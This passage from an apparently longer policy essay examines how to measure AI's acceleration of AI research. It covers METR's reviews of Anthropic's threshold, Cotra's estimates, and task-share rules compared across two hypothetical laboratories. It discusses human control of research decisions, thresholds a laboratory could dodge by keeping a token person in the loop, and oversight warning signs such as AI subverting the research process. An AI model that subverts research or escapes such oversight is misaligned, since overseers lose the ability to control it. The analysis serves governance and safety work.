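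If a company's pace doubles and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7, not 2. With an old rate of 1 and a new rate of 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, so the rate without AI would be 1.2 and the speed-up is 2/1.2. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2, and if it is 3 times, 2.1.

Staff gave a much higher estimate for themselves. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very loose evidence.

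METR saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would become a significant bottleneck to the acceleration within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic's redactions include these details, key intermediate measures and the estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's concern that publishing them could help other developers is fair, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's word on the question that matters most for the future. METR acknowledges this, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

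### A quarter automated and twice as fast

In August 2026, Anthropic's index put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 or above and none at AL5. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October and judged that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. These figures are hard to reconcile if only the work at AL4 counts as automated.

The reason is Amdahl's law. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. (This assumes the index is a share of hours, which Anthropic hasn't said.) Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that the researchers must have become far more than 1.35 times as fast.

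1. A model's capability depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training computing didn't accelerate, so algorithmic progress has to account for the whole increase. If f is the fraction of the old progress that came from algorithms, doubling the total means that algorithmic progress goes 1 + 1/f times as fast, which is 3 times for f = 1/2 and 2.5 times for f = 2/3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
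2. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and computing for experiments. If the two count equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, output grows with the square root of labour. A gain of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for October 2026 is about 10 times.

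Cotra compares the tenfold figure to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. A company couldn't get the same effect by hiring ten times as many people, since they would get in each other's way.

Most of the missing speed must come from the roughly 64% of the work at AL3, where people still make the decisions. When tasks speed up by different amounts, Amdahl's law becomes

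$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/x_i}$$

where w is a task's share of the old hours and x is how many times faster it goes. Suppose the work at AL4 takes no time and the 10% below AL3 goes at its old speed. To make researchers four times faster overall, the work at AL3 would have to go 4.3 times faster. To make them nine times faster, it would have to go nearly sixty times faster, which isn't credible for work that a person directs step by step. If AI also doubled the speed of the last 10%, a factor of about ten would be enough. The top of Cotra's range therefore needs AI to help a good deal even with the tasks that the index rates lowest.

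A task share with the cut-off at AL4 leaves all of this out, so it can understate AI's effect as well as overstate it. Suppose people in Laboratory A had kept charge of all six kinds of work, with AI assisting at AL3 on each, and every kind went four times as fast. The laboratory's overall speedup would be slightly more than the 3.6 times it reaches with 90% of its hours automated and AI working at five times human speed. Its automated share would be 0%, so a regulator relying on the share would miss the speedup.

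METR raised this possibility in May, when it objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, while people were still directing nearly all the work (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

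Lowering the cut-off to AL3 would not solve the problem. Anthropic's share would then be over 90%, but it would be the same whether AL3 work went four times faster or only 10% faster.

### How far to trust the doubling

Cotra's reasoning is sound within its limits, but it magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If the estimate is 1.4, which METR gets when it includes all developers' models, the first two steps give a labour gain of about 2.6 to 3.2, instead of 6 to 9 for a full doubling. If it is 1.1, the lowest figure in the table, they give 1.3 to 1.4, which the 26% of work at AL4 could almost explain on its own. Bot Mutiny mentions two explanations that METR offers for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

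Cotra finds it striking that the tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report. This seems to be weak support, because an emoji poll in which people rate their own productivity could easily be wrong by a factor of several, in which case the agreement would be luck. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, a post on Redwood Research's blog called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Its author didn't rule this out, but said that believing it would radically shorten their timelines.

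Another doubt is that AECI's benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may be smaller on messier work. AI is also best at research aimed at such benchmarks, because agents can try an idea, see the score and try again. Anthropic could therefore be improving twice as fast as before at whatever it can measure, with a much smaller speedup elsewhere. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

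### What this means for human bottlenecks

Human direction may be a bottleneck even if progress has doubled while people still choose the goals. At Laboratory A, staff keep 100 of every 1,000 hours of work. At twice the old speed, a 1,000-hour project takes 500 hours, and the human part is a fifth of that. At five times the old speed the human part is half, and at ten times it is all of it. A bottleneck of this size would barely be noticeable at a speed-up of 2, and METR's estimate of AI's own contribution is below 2.

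Cotra's figure would be much stronger evidence. If people still did 10% of the work at the old speed, research could become at most ten times faster. A laboratory whose researchers are ten times faster would already be at that limit, so either people's share is smaller, or AI is also speeding up their decisions by drafting options and running quick tests to settle arguments. METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which fits the second explanation. People can remain in charge of decisions that take them far less time.

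If researchers and chips for experiments count equally and the elasticity between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra says a full doubling of capabilities requires a factor of 2.5 to 3. So anyone who accepts that doubling and attributes nearly all of it to AI must reject a strong computing bottleneck, unless Anthropic's computing for experiments also grew unusually fast. Someone confident in the bottleneck has reason to think the true acceleration is closer to 1.4. Anthropic redacted the part of the report with the evidence on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks that would help to decide between these views.

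## Writing a threshold from weighted tasks

A threshold has to turn a laboratory's task ratings and weights into a yes or no. Lawmakers can do this in several ways, and their choice determines which of the two hypothetical laboratories crosses the threshold. In Laboratory A, people still handle ideation and research direction. In Laboratory B, AI does both, and people only run experiments.

### Five rules, two laboratories

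| Rule | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours rule: AI does at least 90% of the work by base-date hours | 90%, triggers | 80%, doesn't trigger |
| Cost rule: AI does at least 85% of the work by cost | 75.6%, doesn't trigger | 88.4%, triggers |
| Full-automation rule: AI does every kind of work | 4 of 6 kinds, doesn't trigger | 5 of 6 kinds, doesn't trigger |
| Key-task rule: AI does both ideation and research direction | Neither, doesn't trigger | Both, triggers |
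| Range: the lowest and highest share by number, time and cost | 75.6% to 95% | 75% to 88.4% |

The hours and cost rules add up weights, so enough coding can make up for a task that AI doesn't do. The full-automation and key-task rules multiply the marks instead. If K is the set of tasks that AI must do before the alarm goes off, they trigger when

$$\prod_{i \in K} a_i = 1$$

and a single 0 inside K keeps the product at 0. K holds all six kinds of work under the full-automation rule and two under the key-task rule. Neither rule needs weights, although leaving a task out of K amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

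The range is harder to use as a trigger. A task share is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so if a law admitted every possible weighting, any laboratory that had automated some tasks but not all of them would have a range of 0% to 100%. The ranges in the table are narrower because they admit only three weightings, but the law must still state whether all three have to agree. At a threshold of 80%, both laboratories' ranges extend from below the threshold to above it. A rule that requires agreement triggers for neither, and a rule that needs only one weighting above the threshold triggers for both. At 90%, B is below the threshold under all three weightings, while A is above it by number, at it by time and below it by cost. Publishing the range shows how much the weights matter, but it doesn't determine whether a laboratory has met the threshold.

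A law can also join two rules with "or" or "and". Both laboratories meet the condition "90% by hours, or both key tasks", but only B meets "75% by hours, and both key tasks". Joining the rules with "or" misses less, so it suits a mild response such as an inspection, while "and" suits a harsher one.

### Alarms that come too early or too late

A threshold is crossed too early if the danger is still small, and too late if the danger has already arrived. A government might fear that research will go too fast for anyone to react, or that people will no longer set the goals of research. The same threshold can be crossed too early for one of these dangers and too late for the other.

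The hours rule may trigger too early in Laboratory A. AI does 900 of the old 1,000 hours there, but people still choose the goals, and research hasn't sped up if AI does those hours no faster than people did. The rule triggers too late in Laboratory B, where AI already chooses the goals but its share stays at 80% until somebody lifts the ban on agents in the cluster. The share could then reach 100% within a day.

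If AI is very fast at Laboratory A, the cost rule triggers late, since research could be going nine times as fast as before without triggering it. The rule can also trigger for reasons unrelated to automation. If Laboratory A had paid $150 an hour for ideation and research direction, instead of $300 and $600, its automated share by cost would be 130,000/145,000, or 90%, and the rule would trigger with the same division of work.

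The main fault of the full-automation rule is that it triggers too late. A laboratory can avoid triggering it indefinitely by keeping one person to watch training runs, and B already does something close to that. The rule can give a false alarm only if the task list leaves out work that people still do, or if the raters score automation too generously. The key-task rule is better at detecting lost control, but it would also trigger for a start-up with five staff and a few rented chips that lets a chatbot pick its projects, even though that company is probably no danger to anyone. It would not trigger for A, however fast A's research became.

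How much these errors matter depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a laboratory is really dangerous once the alarm has gone off, E the cost of acting needlessly, and D the cost of failing to act when the danger is real. Acting is the better choice when pD is greater than (1 − p)E, which means

$$p > \frac{E}{D + E}$$

If the response is an inspection, E, the harm from responding needlessly, is small. If D, the harm from a missed danger, is 99 times as large, a government should inspect whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If the response is sabotage of a rival's laboratory, as in the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks and his co-authors, E may include a war. If a needless attack is as bad as a missed danger, the government should attack only when the probability is above 50%.

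A fairly accurate rule can fall well short of that. Suppose a government applies a rule to 200 laboratories, of which 10 are dangerous, and the rule triggers for 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It triggers for 9 dangerous laboratories and 19 harmless ones, so p is 9/28, or 32%. That is easily enough to justify inspecting all 28, but not attacking them, since 19 pose no such danger.

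Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. A state that waits until AI does every task has almost no time left to act, which was Abecassis's objection to using full automation as a red line. Attaching different responses to different thresholds helps with mild responses but not with force, because an automated share high enough to leave little doubt is reached too late to be of much use.

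### What an outside government could see

| Rule | What an inspector needs | What a foreign government could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Task ratings, and time records from before automation | Approximate headcount |
| Cost | The same, plus pay for each kind of work | Approximate headcount and advertised salaries |
| Full automation | Ratings for every task, and evidence that no person does any of them | Very little |
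| Key tasks | Records of who proposed and who decided | Almost nothing |
| Range | Everything the hours and cost rules need, plus counts of finished items | Approximate headcount and advertised salaries |

Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start by estimating headcount and computing use from public sources. Neither figure gives the share of tasks automated. They also suggest metrics that companies could report confidentially to governments, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. The record of high-stakes decisions comes closest to the information required for the key-task rule. A company's own government could demand that record by law, but a rival government would need a treaty or spies to get it.

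METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access even a friendly inspector needs. According to thezvi, the evaluators saw the history of algorithmic efficiency and internal documents on autonomous research, as well as the data already described, and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Even so, they could only place the pace between about 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. A foreign intelligence service with a fraction of that access could hardly tell 80% automation from 90%.

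A low task share also gives little reassurance. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes pairing each "tripwire", an AI capability that should set off strong precautions, with a "limit eval", the hardest and most realistic test that anyone could run in principle. Easier tests are useful if failing them is strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval. For automated research, a limit eval might be to let AI run a laboratory's whole research cycle for three months without help. A low task share is weak evidence that AI would fail this test. Laboratory B's agents might pass easily, because only a security rule keeps them out of the cluster.

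### The thresholds developers use

The large developers have written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies, but none of these thresholds is based on a count of tasks. The most recent is Anthropic's, in a policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets its threshold of "dramatic acceleration" under two conditions.

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
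2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each have two levels. The table gives them as published in April 2025 and September 2025, respectively. Later editions may differ.

| Developer | Threshold in brief | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
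| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Speed-up |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Added staff |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replacing staff, or speed-up |
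| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Replacing staff |

Google DeepMind's automation level is the closest to a task list, with research teams in place of tasks, but its use of "any" team is ambiguous. If "any" means at least one, the threshold is met when AI can replace the team that is easiest to replace. If it means every team, the threshold is close to full automation.

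Karnofsky noted in 2024 that companies had given little explanation of how they chose their tripwires, so we can only guess why they avoid task shares. One likely reason is that fast progress is more directly tied to the harm, since it leaves less time to find and fix problems, whoever does the work. A company can also measure its pace from benchmark scores it already has, without agreeing on a list of research tasks or their weights, although someone still has to choose and weight the benchmarks. If a threshold instead compares AI with an employee, managers already know what a mid-career engineer can do.

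A speed-up threshold picks out different laboratories from a control threshold. The Redwood Research post on Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure offers a rough conversion. Let L be the labour acceleration, meaning how many times faster employees would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. If computing for experiments stays the same, the pace P of AI progress is about

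$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

where two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. Using the speed-ups that Amdahl's law gives for the invented laboratories as L produces this table.

| How fast AI does its part | Pace of progress, Laboratory A | Pace of progress, Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as fast as people | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.6 | 1.9 |

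At 100 times human speed, laboratory A exceeds Anthropic's threshold of 2 and laboratory B stays just under it, although AI sets the goals only in B.

### METR's two reviews

METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risk from automated research, and the reviews show how hard it is to tell when a company has reached its own threshold.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report didn't support it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's tests had become too easy to tell models apart, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed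 with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

That second piece of evidence was available only because Anthropic had released the model. For a model that a company uses only internally, a lack of public reports is very weak evidence. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

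Anthropic had updated its threshold by the time of its next report, in August. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the company replaced simple definitions with more specific ones. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez explains the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. This seems to be what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The official answer changed over the following three months.

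- In August, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe its models had reached the line.
- In early November, it told investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its second review. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line by then.
- On 9 November, the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
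- On 10 November, an amended prospectus announced that Anthropic had met it.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other rests on the company's overall pace and what it expects from future models. The second includes expectations because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes.

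The policy's loose words, "expect" and "plausibly", make early alarms more likely. That seems right for the response Anthropic has attached to the line. Rodriguez reports that by the time the company reaches the line, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. If the alarm is early, Anthropic will have paid for good security sooner than it had to. The same words would be worrying in a state's threat of sabotage, because the state could then attack a laboratory over a model that nobody has trained.

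Whether the threshold has been met also depends on the base date. METR measured the current pace at 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, and coding agents were already in use for part of that period. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% during that period, the current pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, times the pace without AI, which is above the threshold. The choice of models matters about as much. thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 shortly before METR included the newest unreleased models.

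### Measuring labour acceleration instead

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes four levels of AI capability. He measures them by how much AI accelerates labour, compared with staff who have only the AI that was public in January 2023. He assumes that the company spends as much on running AI as on salaries and has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to get used to it.

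- 3x AIs speed up research labour threefold. He expected them to seem as smart as a fairly junior engineer, with far more knowledge and some stupid mistakes, and to raise the overall pace of progress about 1.6 times.
- 10x AIs would seem as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company and raise the overall pace about 3.2 times.
- AIs that dominate top human experts would beat them at virtually all work doable from a computer, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost.
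- Very generally superhuman AIs would be far better than people at almost all such work.

Greenblatt later wished that he had added a level for AI able to automate AI research fully.

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to anything a government cares about. AI doing 90% of the work may be far less useful than employees working ten times as fast. It is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough to instruct the AI, and much of what AI does may be work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Labour acceleration is based on usefulness, so worthless extra code doesn't raise it. Greenblatt also prefers it to the overall speed-up because it doesn't depend on how much limited computing power holds research back, which experts disagree about.

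Setting a threshold, however, requires an estimate of how much labour acceleration would double the overall pace of progress. The formula in the Redwood post gives 5.3. The post also calls exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give 21 and 3.7 respectively, and it puts the estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the uplift would have to be about ten times the fourfold gain in its staff survey, or about 40. Lawmakers who wanted to limit labour acceleration to stop progress from doubling could therefore cite expert estimates for limits ranging from about 4 to about 40.

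Labour acceleration is no easier to measure, because it compares the present with a hypothetical company. For now, it can only be estimated by asking people or reasoning from a model. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but the guess in the Redwood post was about 1.55. The post suggested surveying employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" and have thought about forecasting, ideally with an outsider running the survey, because careful answers from a few such people would be more useful than quick answers from everyone.

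A commenter on Greenblatt's levels raised a harder problem. Companies use AI to generate and grade the training data for newer models. If they lost that AI, even staff working at double speed might not be able to replace it, so by the definition AI might already have passed 2x. Greenblatt answered that he meant only work that employees do or typically would do. The commenter replied that the definition could then miss an AI that is poor at ordinary research tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress speeds up sharply. Greenblatt then suggested a trigger of either 2x labour acceleration on that ordinary work or an overall pace above 1.5x. Measuring labour acceleration therefore still requires a task list, because somebody has to decide which work counts as what employees typically do.

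The best defense of task shares is that a list of tasks shows where people remain in control. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses, for instance, that Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude was fully autonomous. A speed-up of 2 doesn't show this, because it could come from a laboratory where people approve every step or from one where AI runs everything but has too few chips to go faster.

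The reply is correct but incomplete, because a rating can record that a person is present without showing that she controls anything. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. One of their example warning signs is a rise in AI's use in high-stakes decisions together with a rise in the defects found in its work. A government that wants to know about both dangers would therefore do better with two measurements than with one large average. It would measure the pace of progress and, separately, collect evidence of who made each of a short list of decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and what they knew.

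### A checklist for a proposed threshold

The six questions below apply to any rule based on a task share, including a rule as short as "fully automated".

1. The list: could two inspectors sort the same week's work into the same tasks? The list should include choosing directions and checking AI's output, and the rule should name who may add, split or retire a task.
2. The cut-off: which automation level counts, and does the rule concern what AI can do or what the laboratory lets it do? An inspector needs something observable that separates the chosen level from the one below, such as the fraction of outputs that a person opened.
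3. The weights: what do they stand for? Hours, pay and importance answer different questions, and a rule about control should not borrow its weights from a theory of productivity. It also matters whether the people who set the weights gain from a high or a low share.
4. The date: do the weights come from before AI took over the work? If the list or the weights change, the regulator should publish the old and new shares side by side for a while.
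5. The combining rule: can a lot of one kind of work make up for none of another? If the government fears losing control of a few decisions, adding up weights is the wrong method, and it should require human control of each of those decisions.
6. The sensitivity: does the answer survive small changes? Before applying the rule, the regulator should split the largest task in two, move one task up or down a level, and recalculate with at least one other reasonable set of weights. If the laboratory crosses the line in some versions and not in others, the result can justify an inspection. It can't justify an attack.
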